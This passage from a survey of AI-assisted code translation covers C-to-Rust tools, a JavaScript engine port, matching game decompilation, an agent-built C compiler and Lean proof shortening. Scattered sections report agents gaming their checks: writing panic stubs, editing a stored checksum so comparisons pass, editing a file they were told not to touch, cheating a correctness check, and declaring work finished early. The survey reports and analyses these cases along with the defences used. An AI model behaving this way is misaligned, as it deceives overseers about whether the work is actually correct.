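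To save context space, IDEAS includes the full bodies of already translated Rust functions only if they are one call away from the function being translated, and just the signatures of the rest. Arvinte and Cornelius found that this did not reduce quality. IDEAS also doesn't let the model choose what to read or where to write, whereas whole-project agents do.

When tests are available, IDEAS replaces each piece of C with its Rust translation inside the working program and runs the tests on the mixed program. Each translation is therefore tested immediately with the code it interacts with. If the Rust `print_label` freed its label, the C version of `check_in` would free it again during the test.

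### From 3,000 lines to 112,000

IDEAS has translated a much larger program than the other tools in this section. With Claude Opus 4.6, it converted libgit2-cli, a command-line program for the version-control system Git, from about 112,000 lines of C to 116,000 lines of Rust. At 12 tokens a line, the C code alone would not fit in a million-token context window. The tool translated some 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables at about 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. One group of 133 depended on each other in a cycle, so the model had to translate them together.

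Arvinte and Cornelius deliberately left out the existing tests, so only the compiler checked the translation. The finished program compiled without any unsafe code. The basic `git help` command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. Several file operations were stubs, and functions for writing to Git's database were missing.

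A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed these problems in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model costs. The program then ran its benchmark script without crashing, and `git blame` gave the same output as the original on Git's own source code. This is good evidence that one command works on one set of files, but much weaker evidence that the other functions work.

Checking only that code compiles predictably leads to stubs. In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues trained a model with compilation as its only reward. Its output compiled 97.9% of the time but was never correct, because the model had learned to write trivial function bodies such as `panic!`, which stops the program.

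Newer models do well on small projects with good tests. IDEAS was tested on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen to exercise difficult uses of memory. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its translations passed every test for 73 projects, and feeding test failures back during translation raised this to 75. With GPT-5.4, the same feedback raised the number from 63 to 70. These scores are not comparable with those on RustRepoTrans, where each task is a single function and the surrounding Rust code already exists.

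Many C projects lack tests of this quality. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries from the C code alone. On average, the tests covered 88% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code) and cost $13.20 per library. As feedback during translation, they worked as well as the expert-written tests. The largest library had about 3,500 lines, and the researchers say that testing a program of millions of lines would first require a reliable way to divide it.

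## One agent translating a whole C project: ACTOR

The tools in the previous section use ordinary software to decide which piece a model translates next and, in most cases, what information it gets. ACTOR leaves both decisions to an agent. Schesch and Ernst (2026) argue in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that an agent with access to every source file can make choices that a function-by-function translator can't. For example, it can replace a C linked list with a `Vec`, Rust's growable array, which requires changing every function that follows the list's pointers together.

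### Two prompts and an ordinary coding agent

ACTOR consists of prompts and a two-step procedure. It has no C parser and no code for splitting programs. Schesch and Ernst ran it on three existing coding agents: Kiro, Claude Code and Codex. These agents can edit files, run commands and start subagents, which are further sessions of the model, each working on one task and reporting back.

The first step is translation, with a prompt of 116 to 536 words, depending on whether the C code builds a program, a library or many variants of both. The agent must write Rust that produces byte-identical output, reproduce the C code's bugs instead of fixing them, and use safe Rust where possible. For a library, it must also keep the original function names and signatures so that existing C programs can call the Rust version. The agent then compiles the Rust and fixes errors until the build succeeds.

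In the second step, validation, the agent receives the C and Rust code and writes tests that run both on the same inputs, starting with low-level functions and working up to their callers. If the outputs differ, it treats the C code as correct and repairs the Rust.

Translation can stop when the compiler accepts the code, but validation has no comparable stopping rule. The agent chooses which functions to test, which inputs to use and what repairs to make, so in effect it also decides when it has tested enough.

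### Access to a project without holding it in the window

An agent that can open every file reads what it judges relevant and can return for more, so it doesn't necessarily have every file in its context window. This differs from fixed chunks, where the model can't see outside its chunk, and from one-shot regeneration, where it receives the whole program at once.

Subagents extend this arrangement to larger projects. The main agent divides the work, deciding which C files each subagent should translate and what else to tell it. Each subagent starts with a fresh context and checks that its part compiles before the next subagent begins. The file contents and compiler errors from its work stay out of the main session.

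Suppose 20 subagents split a project of 100,000 lines evenly. At 12 tokens a line, each reads 60,000 tokens of C and writes about as many tokens of Rust. If each returns a 1,000-token report, the main session grows by 20,000 tokens, whereas doing all the work in one session would add about 2.4 million.

Conventions that span several parts remain a risk. A subagent translating the guesthouse's `book` function could infer from reading `cost` and `clash` that the end day is the day of departure. If it doesn't read them, it depends on the main agent to mention the convention when assigning the task.

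Schesch and Ernst did not test ACTOR with subagents disabled, and most of their programs are too small to need subagents. The largest program in their main benchmark has 6,611 lines, or about 79,000 tokens, which fits comfortably in a current model's context window.

### Results on 210 small programs and one large one

The main benchmark comes from TRACTOR, the DARPA programme for translating C to Rust. MIT Lincoln Laboratory builds and runs the tests. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes them. A translation passes if it gives the same output, error messages and return codes as the compiled C program on every test. For libraries, the tests compare the data the functions return or change.

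Schesch and Ernst report scores out of 338, but 128 of these cases are variants of a single program. SPHINCS+, a library for digital signatures, compiles into 128 versions with different hash functions and security settings. The other 210 cases are separate programs, mostly with fewer than 1,000 lines. This table separates the two groups:

| System | Separate programs passed (of 210) | SPHINCS+ variants passed (of 128) | Unsafe share of Rust lines |
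| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| ACTOR with Kiro | 197 | 128 | 50% |
| The same, without validation | 194 | 36 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 203 | 116 | 53% |
| ACTOR with Codex | 200 | 44 | 39% |
| C2Rust | 204 | 0 | 70% |
| Laertes | 201 | 0 | 66% |
| C2SaferRust | 154 | 0 | 59% |
| SmartC2Rust | 40 | 0 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one reply | 156 | 0 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, one reply | 154 | 0 | 10% |
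| Kimi K2.5, one reply | 118 | 0 | 17% |

ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes entirely from SPHINCS+. On the separate programs, C2Rust, which is rule-based, passed slightly more than any version of ACTOR, although it left more unsafe code. All 128 of C2Rust's SPHINCS+ failures occurred because two C files declare a function called `randombytes` with different return types, and C2Rust copied both declarations. ACTOR noticed and resolved the conflict, which shows the benefit of an agent looking across files, but this single fix counts as 128 successes in the benchmark.

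Laertes and C2SaferRust both rewrite C2Rust's output, so they inherited the fault. SmartC2Rust, which translates a program in segments, was handicapped because it needs a runnable program and 149 of the 210 cases are libraries. An earlier draft, *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, reports that on 21 programs from SmartC2Rust's own benchmark, SmartC2Rust passed 100% of the tests and ACTOR passed 95%. The later paper omits this comparison.

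Validation helped most on SPHINCS+, where it raised the number of passing variants from 36 to 128. On the separate programs, it added only three passes. A signature library is unusually easy to check because a small mistake in a hash function changes its whole output.

Much of the remaining unsafe code is there because C programs must be able to call the translated libraries. Passing data to and from C requires raw pointers, and their use spreads into the surrounding functions. On a second benchmark without this requirement, only about 1% of ACTOR's output was unsafe.

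With Kiro, translating and validating all the TRACTOR programs cost $93, or about $2 per thousand lines of Rust. SPHINCS+ took 76 minutes and cost $3.61. Claude Code cost about six times as much overall because it is priced differently. Validation accounted for about 58% of the cost and time.

### Unequal models and budgets

Schesch and Ernst don't name the models behind Kiro, Claude Code, C2SaferRust or SmartC2Rust. Only the comparison between ACTOR on Codex and a single reply uses the same named model, GPT-5.4, on both sides. On the separate programs, ACTOR on Codex passed 200 and the single reply passed 154.

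This is good evidence for the agent as a whole, but the agent could compile, write tests and retry without limit, while the single-reply baseline had only one attempt. No experiment compared ACTOR with the same agent restricted to one function at a time, so the results don't isolate the benefit of seeing the whole project.

IDEAS, Intel's fixed pipeline, is a closer comparison. With GPT-5.4, ACTOR passed 77 of the 86 cases (90%) that Schesch and Ernst took from TRACTOR's second battery. Arvinte and Cornelius found that IDEAS, using the same model, passed 79% of projects from that battery, or 88% with feedback from expert-written tests. ACTOR wrote its own tests, so part of its advantage may come from validation. The project lists also differ slightly, and IDEAS had the harder task of keeping its core translation free of unsafe code.

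### Hidden tests that disagree with the C code

The second benchmark was CRUST-Bench, which supplies the Rust function signatures. Schesch and Ernst used 87 of its 100 projects, after excluding 13 with faulty tests. The median project has 449 lines and the largest has 25,436. Schesch and Ernst don't say whether ACTOR translated the largest one correctly.

Without access to the benchmark's tests, ACTOR with Kiro passed 56 projects, and GPT-5.4 passed 50 in a single reply. One-shot regeneration was nearly as good on these mostly small projects, whose signatures were already chosen. When both had access to the tests and could repair their work, ACTOR passed 82 and GPT-5.4 passed 64.

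Schesch and Ernst examined the 26 projects that ACTOR passed only with access to the tests. They say that in 21 of these, the tests required something the C code doesn't do. For example, one C library prints a newline after each entry, but the Rust test rejects output with that newline. The other five had real translation bugs. If the 21 count as correct, ACTOR faithfully translated 77 projects without seeing the tests.

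The earlier draft reported 80 of 95 projects without the tests, a much higher proportion than 56 of 87. It also listed test programs among the starting files, which the later version doesn't mention. That might explain the difference, but neither version discusses it.

The TRACTOR tests were hidden from the agent too, but its developers had seen how it failed. They added guidance on program variants after the agent translated only one of SPHINCS+'s hash functions. The number of passing variants rose from 80 of 128 in the draft to all 128 in the later paper. Schesch and Ernst acknowledge that some of that gain may come from tuning to this program.

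### Which instructions mattered

Schesch and Ernst removed parts of the prompt and repeated the experiments with Claude Code:

| Prompt | TRACTOR (of 338) | CRUST-Bench, tests hidden (of 87) | CRUST-Bench, tests visible (of 87) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Full | 319 | 56 | 75 |
| No advice to divide the work | 313 | 56 | 79 |
| No instruction to compile and fix errors | 249 | 31 | 73 |
| No guidance on program variants | 204 | 55 | 76 |
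| No special guidance at all | 171 | 41 | 75 |

Advice on dividing the work made no clear difference, because the agent divided it anyway. This doesn't show that subagents are unnecessary, since the agent could still use them. Without the instruction to compile and fix errors, the agent often declared the work finished too early. Removing the guidance on variants reduced passes by 115, which is consistent with the 127 SPHINCS+ variants that fail when the agent supports only one.

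The most useful instructions contained information the agent couldn't learn from the source. When Schesch and Ernst had it translate libraries using the prompt for ordinary programs, only 4 of 149 passed. The agent wrote Rust that compiled, but C programs couldn't call it.

The table also weakens one of their arguments. They conclude that ACTOR's prompts and division of work matter because SWE-agent, another coding agent, passed only 32 of 100 projects on CRUST-Bench's public leaderboard. But when the tests were visible, Claude Code passed 75 of 87 projects with or without the special guidance. A difference between the models seems likelier to explain most of SWE-agent's lower score.

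### Translations that left things out

Some of ACTOR's translations failed because they left things out. One C program did all its work inside `assert()`, a debugging check that C compilers can turn off. The agent translated the version with those checks turned off, so its Rust program was empty. With Claude Code, 12 SPHINCS+ variants failed because the Rust copied only part of the data, such as 16 of 32 bytes. With Codex, 84 variants failed because only one hash function worked.

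In some other cases, the C program stopped reading at the first zero byte or cut off long lines, whereas the Rust version read everything. Schesch and Ernst consider the Rust behaviour arguably better, but it breaks their instruction to reproduce the C code's behaviour.

### TRACTOR's six teams and libgit2

TRACTOR began in June 2025 with six teams whose methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly program analysis. In a 2026 keynote, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach, the DARPA official in charge, said it was too early to name winners. *ORBIT* cites the first official evaluation, in which the teams passed 82.2% of the first battery on average, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. Results on that battery are weak evidence about large projects, because its 123 programs average about 40 lines. In Schesch and Ernst's experiments, both C2Rust and ACTOR with Kiro passed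 all of them.

A much harder test followed with libgit2, a library version of Git. The evaluators' modified version has about 100,000 lines, or roughly 1.2 million tokens, so an agent can't fit it all in a million-token window. According to Schesch and Ernst, DARPA's team reported that ACTOR was the only one of six translators to produce anything "even close to correct". The evaluators also rated its code the most idiomatic, at 4.2 out of 5, with the next best at 3.6.

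This is the strongest evidence that selective reading works on a large project, particularly because DARPA chose the program. But Schesch and Ernst say "close to correct" without giving a test score. They also don't say which models the other teams used or how much those teams spent. Okhravi and colleagues had also simplified the program's memory management, which makes the simplified version easier to express in Rust than the original.

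Galois, another TRACTOR team, is more sceptical of AI-only rewriting. Its *CRISP & CLEAR* says that this approach leads to compiler errors, trouble with token limits and unpredictable hallucinations. The libgit2 result suggests that token limits, at least, need not stop an agent from translating a project of this size.

### Comparisons that favour more structure

*ORBIT* compares an agent with and without a fixed procedure, using Qwen3-Coder-480B in both cases. In the simple version, the agent received one prompt to translate the whole project. In the full version, software arranged the functions in dependency order, created empty Rust versions and made the agent fill them in one at a time. While working on each function, the agent could still open any file in the C and Rust projects.

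Both versions translated every function of a 213-line program. On LTRE, a 1,212-line program for matching text patterns, the simple agent completed only 64.4% of the functions. Seven were missing and six were stubs. The project still compiled, and it passed its tests because the agent had written only 12, while the original had about 450. The full version completed every function, but its translation of LTRE failed a test. The simple agent's translation of a third program, which had 2,901 lines, didn't compile.

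This disagrees with ACTOR's finding that advice to divide the work is largely unnecessary. Differences between models may explain much of the disagreement, since *ORBIT* reports that incomplete work is especially common with open models. A checklist of functions is also stronger than advice, because software can block the agent from continuing until it has filled in every function. *ORBIT* had to check for comments such as `TODO`, because some agents deleted the placeholder and left only a comment.

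*His2Trans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code alone with a pipeline that reuses examples from earlier C-to-Rust migrations. On ten modules of the operating system OpenHarmony, the pipeline passed 94.9% of tests on average and Claude Code passed 80.1%. One module with four tests accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap. In that module, one function should notify other programs of a change, but Claude Code's version only reports success.

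Claude Code's instructions didn't require it to keep the original interfaces, and it had no access to the migration examples. It therefore lacked the kind of information that accounted for the difference in ACTOR's library experiment. The models also differed, since the pipeline used DeepSeek V4 Pro. On eight small independent projects, both systems passed every test, and Claude Code left less unsafe code (4.0% of lines compared with 8.6%).

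A third comparison, *ReCodeAgent* (2026), found that a workflow with several specialised agents produced code that compiled for 89 of CRUST-Bench's 100 projects, compared with 41 for SWE-agent. On the 40 projects where both produced code that compiled, the workflow passed 88.0% of tests and SWE-agent passed 78.3%. SWE-agent's 41 matches its score on the public leaderboard, so this comparison may also involve an older model.

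### Defects on inputs outside the tests

ACTOR's scores depend on which inputs the tests include. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, ran 149 of ACTOR's TRACTOR translations alongside the original programs on newly generated inputs. The comparison counted differences only where the C standard defines the program's behaviour, and found defects in 36 translations, including 26 that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

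Number parsing accounts for about half of the defects. A guesthouse program might read the length of a stay like this:

```c
scanf("%d", &nights);
```

A natural Rust translation reads a line and converts it:

```rust
let nights: i32 = line.parse().unwrap();
```

The C program and its Rust translation both accept `12`. If the user types a space first, the C program still reads 12, but the Rust program crashes. An agent that tests only cleanly formatted input won't find this crash.

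Of the 26 accepted translations with defects, 14 differed from the C only in how they parse numbers, and nine crashed on missing input or text in an unexpected encoding. These inputs are mostly unusual, so the programs may still work in ordinary use. But the defects can be serious when a translation replaces existing software, because other programs may depend on what the original accepts. The true number of defective translations is probably higher than 26, because Hassnain's tests caught only about 42% of the bugs planted in ACTOR's translations to measure the tests' sensitivity.

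Hassnain tested translations from 11 systems and found defects in the output of every system, including fixed pipelines, so the problem isn't specific to agents. Hassnain also replayed ACTOR's recorded benchmark inputs and found defects only in translations that the benchmark had already rejected. The benchmark therefore compared outputs properly but used too few inputs.

One way to find more of these inputs is to separate testing from repair. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) does this with ACToR, a different system with a similar name. One agent may edit only the Rust program, while another may edit only the tests and looks for inputs on which the C and Rust programs disagree. They take turns, and after each turn the software undoes any changes the agent made outside its own files, so the translating agent can't make a failing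 test pass by weakening it.

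## Software rebuilt against an exact reference

Comparing a program's output exposes a fault only if some test input makes the output wrong. ACTOR's defective translations passed the benchmark's tests because none of the inputs did this. The comparison can be stricter when an existing program provides the exact result expected at an intermediate step, or even the exact finished machine code.

### A JavaScript engine in two languages

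Ladybird is a web browser written mainly in C++. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, ported part of LibJS, which runs the JavaScript in web pages, to Rust. A lexer splits the JavaScript into words and symbols, a parser arranges these into a syntax tree, and a generator turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. Kling ported these three stages but not the part that executes the bytecode.

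In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes the port as human-directed. Kling decided what to port, in what order and what the Rust should look like, and steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. Different models then reviewed the draft for mistakes in several passes. The port produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand. At 12 tokens a line, the code is about 300,000 tokens long, more than twice the longest reply that Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can write.

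From the start, Kling required the C++ and Rust versions to produce byte-for-byte identical syntax trees and bytecode. Suppose a script contains the guesthouse's formula `(end - start) * rate` and a faulty Rust parser ignores the brackets. For a stay from day 10 to day 13 at a rate of 1, the faulty version computes `13 - 10 * 1`, which gives the correct answer, 3. A test of the result would pass at that rate, but the two syntax trees differ at every rate.

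Kling found no regressions in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard suite for JavaScript engines, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running in lockstep and checked that they agreed on every script. This comparison is valuable because real pages contain odd input that nobody would think of putting in a test, but it would miss a mistranslated feature that none of those scripts used.

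To produce the same bytecode, the Rust version copies details of the C++ version, such as how it assigns registers, which are numbered slots for temporary values. Kling says the result isn't idiomatic Rust and plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version. Exact comparison will be less useful for that cleanup, because a simpler way of assigning registers would change the bytecode even if every script still behaved the same.

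In June 2026 Kling made human responsibility a general policy. In a statement that Willison quotes, Kling says the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must also decide whether those changes belong in it and answer for the consequences.

### Matching a finished game

Game companies usually sell only machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. Compiling source code into machine code discards most names, all comments and much of the structure. Decompilation reconstructs source code from the machine code. In matching decompilation, which is popular with fans of old games, the new source must produce exactly the same bytes as the original game when compiled with the original compiler and settings. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls the original bytes an answer key, because an agent can check its work against them for hours without a person grading the attempts.

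The machine code is already divided into functions, and each has its own bytes to match. Lewis, in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, describes the following loop for the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*:

1. A script ranks the unmatched functions by estimated difficulty, using features such as the number of instructions and branches, and picks the easiest.
2. Claude writes C code for that function, compiles it, compares the result with the original and tries again.
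3. If ten attempts bring no progress, Claude should record the function as difficult and stop.
4. If the function matches, Claude adds it to the project and rebuilds the game. It should save the change only if the game's checksum, a short code computed from all its bytes, equals the original's.

Functions without a match stay in the project as assembly, a readable form of machine code, so the whole game can be built at any stage. If every byte matches, the rebuilt game behaves like the original on every input, tested or not. The check also rules out mismatches between functions, which caused many of the C-to-Rust translations to fail.

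Completeness is also easy to measure, as the share of functions or bytes matched. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that this share rose quickly from about 25% to 58% for *Snowboard Kids 2*, then stalled at around 75%. Claude gave up almost immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions. It also had trouble with graphics code and mathematics, including an inverse square root of only 86 instructions that Lewis couldn't match either, after months of trying.

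A higher percentage of matching code did not always mean that a full match was closer. Lewis tried a permuter, a program that makes huge numbers of small random changes in search of a better match. A change could raise the percentage by deleting a function call that the game needs. Claude then treated the permuter's odd changes as clues and wasted further attempts on them. Lewis eventually removed the permuter.

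The project reached 100% in May 2026, and volunteers decompiled some of the hardest functions themselves. Decompiling the first *Snowboard Kids* then took 84 days, compared with 596 for its sequel. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) attributes only part of that difference to AI, because Lewis had by then spent nearly two years on a similar project. Experts intervened in about 4.8% of the commits (saved changes) that added a match.

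### Identical bytes from very different source

Many pieces of source code can compile to the same machine code. Here are two invented versions of the guesthouse's `cost` function in C, for bookings that consist of three whole numbers:

```c
int func_80041A2C(int *a, int b) {
    return (a[2] - a[1]) * b;
}

int cost(struct booking *stay, int rate) {
    return (stay->end - stay->start) * rate;
}
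```

Both functions read the third number, subtract the second and multiply, so a compiler would normally produce the same bytes for each. A byte match therefore can't show which version is better. Even a function that matches exactly can break when somebody edits the program. If a programmer adds the number of guests to the booking between the room and the start day, the compiler adjusts `cost` automatically, but the other function reads the wrong numbers without warning.

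Lewis considers matches that are "byte-perfect but ugly" little better than the original assembly for understanding or modifying a game. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis noted that many functions still had automatically generated names and much of the data had no clear structure. The code also contained assembly instructions included only to make the compiler choose particular registers. Without them, the game would play the same but no longer match the original, so the exact check favours less natural code, as it does in LibJS.

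### Readable code that was wrong

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, a first-person shooter from 2009. Three agents decompiled the game to C++ while a fourth reviewed their work, and they tracked progress with one task per source file. Once a function was decompiled, it was of little further use in the context window, so the team triggered compaction when the window was 42% full instead of the default 90%. As the window filled, the agents still moved on before finishing a function or closed tasks without checking them properly. An hourly reminder to reread the project's instructions helped.

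After a month they had decompiled about 80% of the game, and it could start, show its menu and load maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had used incorrect types and function signatures, invented some logic and removed logic they judged unnecessary. They had also replaced direct access to the game's settings with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

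Heumann blames the lack of an objective definition of correctness. The team had also asked for modernised, portable code, so the reviewing agent could not easily tell an error from an improvement. When an agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the comment instead of comparing the code with the game. The team then put modernisation aside and added an automatic check that passed or failed each function.

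The agents at first tried to cheat this check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. By October, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte. The 16% that were present but did not match may still be correct, because different machine code can do the same thing, but the byte comparison cannot show whether they are.

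Lewis had a similar problem with cheating. When Claude could not match one function, it changed the stored checksum of the original game so that the comparison would succeed, and Lewis had to undo all the work that followed. Lewis now uses hooks, small programs that run before an agent acts, to block edits to the checksum. The hooks work better than instructions but not perfectly, since Claude once wrote a Python script to edit a file it had been told not to touch.

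### The closure of decomp.dev

Hobbyists tracked their decompilation projects on the website decomp.dev, which announced its closure on 15 October 2026. Its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, said that matching a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra speed this up significantly when people guide and review their work. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that it had become impossible to keep track of which projects were mainly human work.

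Encounter mostly complains about what happened to the community. Some people copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them without contributing anything back, while others rushed out barely working ports of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The site's progress percentages had motivated volunteers, but Encounter now calls the activity "a hollow numbers game". An exact check makes it easy to raise such a percentage without improving the names or structure that would make the source useful.

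Many of the recent successes depended on earlier human effort as well as AI, although Koebler's headline says AI has made the work "too easy". TechSpot notes that volunteers had spent five or six years on some of these games before AI finished the remaining work, and that the tools for comparing and rebuilding code had also improved.

### Two compilers for one kernel

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. The code was new rather than translated, but GCC, an established compiler, provided a reference for how compiled programs should behave. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. At 100,000 lines, the compiler is about as long as libgit2 and also too long for a million-token window.

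Each session started with an empty context and relied on progress notes in the project's files. To save context, Carlini made the test software print only a few lines and write the details to a log. By default, each agent ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could tell when something had stopped working. Different agents had different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

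The agents could easily divide the work while many separate tests were failing, because each could take a different test. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test software returned some of the selected files to GCC and tried again. With one faulty file among 1,024, halving the group each time would find it in ten builds. Different random selections also led the agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Intel's IDEAS similarly tests Rust translations inside a working C program, but replaces one piece at a time.

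Some pairs of files worked separately but failed when the new compiler built both. Such faults are harder to find. If the new compiler builds a random tenth of the files, a given faulty file is included in about one build in ten, but a given pair in only one in a hundred. Halving doesn't work either when the two files end up in different halves, because each half then passes. Carlini used delta debugging, which removes smaller groups and keeps whatever is needed for the failure. Suppose that files 2 and 7 out of eight fail together:

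- The new compiler builds only files 1–4, then only files 5–8. Both kernels work, so neither half is enough to cause the failure.
- GCC takes back files 3 and 4, then also 5 and 6. The kernel still fails, so those four files are irrelevant.
- Among files 1, 2, 7 and 8, the kernel still fails after GCC takes back 1 and 8, but works if GCC takes back 2 or 7. The fault therefore needs both 2 and 7.

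The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Near the end of the project, though, new features and fixes often broke existing features, even after Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes. Several limitations also remained despite repeated attempts to remove them, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

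One of those limitations involves the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, which must fit within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version exceeded 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this step. Because the kernel then starts normally, a boot test would not reveal that part of the compiler is missing.

### Gaps in the three references

The comparisons differ in what has to match and in how many inputs they cover:

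| Project | What has to match | Inputs covered | What can still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LibJS port | Syntax trees and bytecode | Scripts from the tests and the pages visited | Rarely used JavaScript features |
| Fully matched game | Machine code | All | Names, types and structure of the source |
| C compiler | Behaviour of the compiled programs | Whatever the tests run | Code the tests don't run, speed, steps left to GCC |

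The compiler had the loosest reference, since its machine code did not have to match GCC's. This gave the agents more freedom in design but also let them produce slow code. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off.

A closer match also preserves more of the original's mistakes. That suits speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly and study the code for glitches to exploit. It is less desirable in a browser, because a Rust parser that reproduces the C++ parser's output exactly will misread any script that the C++ parser misreads. Correcting such an error means deliberately differing from the reference, and a person has to decide which differences to allow.

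## Shortening Lean proofs without changing what they prove

A model shortening a Lean proof can change every step as long as the theorem's statement stays the same, because Lean's kernel checks the new proof against that statement. This gives the model much more freedom than it has when porting a program, where it must reproduce the original program's output. The kernel also checks every step of the proof, while tests of a port cover only a sample of inputs.

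### Why machine-written proofs are long

Developers often train theorem-proving models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them each time Lean accepts a proof. A long proof gets the same reward as a short one, so nothing in the training discourages redundant steps. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the theorem-proving system Seed-Prover proved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines, with 16 times as many characters as the ordinary written proof.

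Such proofs are hard to read and can be slow to compile. At 12 language-model tokens a line, this one is about 52,000 tokens long and would fit easily in a current context window. Researchers who shorten proofs usually count Lean tokens instead, which are the individual names, numbers and symbols in Lean code. A long lemma name counts as one token, and comments are not counted. The olympiad proof has 36,478 Lean tokens, the unit used for proof lengths in the rest of this section.

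A shortening system has to keep the statement and its definitions fixed and reject any proof that contains `sorry`. Lean's `grind?` command runs an automatic prover and suggests a way to write the step. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, found that when the prover fails, the suggestion contains a `sorry`. Without a separate check, this would look like the best proof available. A proof could also cite the theorem it is supposed to prove. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, prevent this by refusing to check a proof if the code above it already defines the theorem.

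The kernel can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past soundness bug, the kind of error that could let a false theorem pass the check. Checking the proof with a second kernel can help catch such errors, and Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself.

### Deleting a step or replacing the argument

The first section stated the theorem `swap` with `sorry` in place of a proof. Here is an invented proof that is longer than it needs to be:

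```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  have h : a + 0 = a := Nat.add_zero a
  induction b with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ n ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The `have` line proves that a + 0 = a, but nothing later uses `h`, so deleting the line leaves a valid proof. The remaining lines prove by induction that the theorem holds when b is 0, and that if it holds for some number n (the assumption `ih`), it also holds for n + 1. Deleting any of these lines would break the proof, so a program that only tries to delete lines would stop after removing the `have` line.

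A much shorter proof uses a different argument:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

Lean's library already contains this theorem as `Nat.add_comm`, so the proof can be a reference to it. Deleting parts of the longer proof can't produce this version, because that lemma doesn't appear there. A system has to work out what the theorem means and find it in the library.

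### ProofOptimizer and repeated sampling

In earlier work, Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues (2024), in *ImProver*, used general-purpose models to rewrite proofs. Gu and colleagues say that this approach can shorten proofs written by people but is ineffective on the long output of trained provers. They therefore trained a small model specifically to simplify proofs. Their system, ProofOptimizer, works as follows:

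1. A linter, which is a rule-based program, removes commands that leave the state of the proof unchanged. (It would keep the unused `have` in `swap`, because that line does add a fact.)
2. A model with 7 billion parameters writes many shorter versions of the proof.
3. Lean checks them, and the system keeps the shortest valid one.
4. The model starts again from that proof.

Hardly any paired examples of long and short proofs existed to train on, so the model had to produce its own. Gu and colleagues collected 145,000 machine-written proofs and had the model make four attempts to simplify each one. They then trained it on the valid results that were at least 20% shorter, and repeated the process twice with the improved model.

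They also tried reinforcement learning, with the reward depending on how much of the proof the model removed. This version did better with a single attempt per proof, but its attempts were less varied. With 32 attempts, it shortened PutnamBench proofs by 21.1% on average, compared with 26.3% for the first version. Gu and colleagues used the first version for repeated shortening, with these results:

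| Proofs | Length before | Length after | Reduction |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| miniF2F (average of 194) | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (average of 75) | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 2025 olympiad, problem 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |

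Most miniF2F problems are at the level of school competitions, while PutnamBench problems come from a harder competition for undergraduates. Each proof in both sets had 2,432 attempts over eight rounds. The reduction for each set is an average that counts every proof equally. Total length fell by only 78% for miniF2F and 45% for PutnamBench, because longer proofs shrank by a smaller percentage.

A longer proof gives the model more to remove, but also more opportunities to break the proof. With 64 attempts per proof, 63% of attempts were valid on miniF2F and 27% on PutnamBench.

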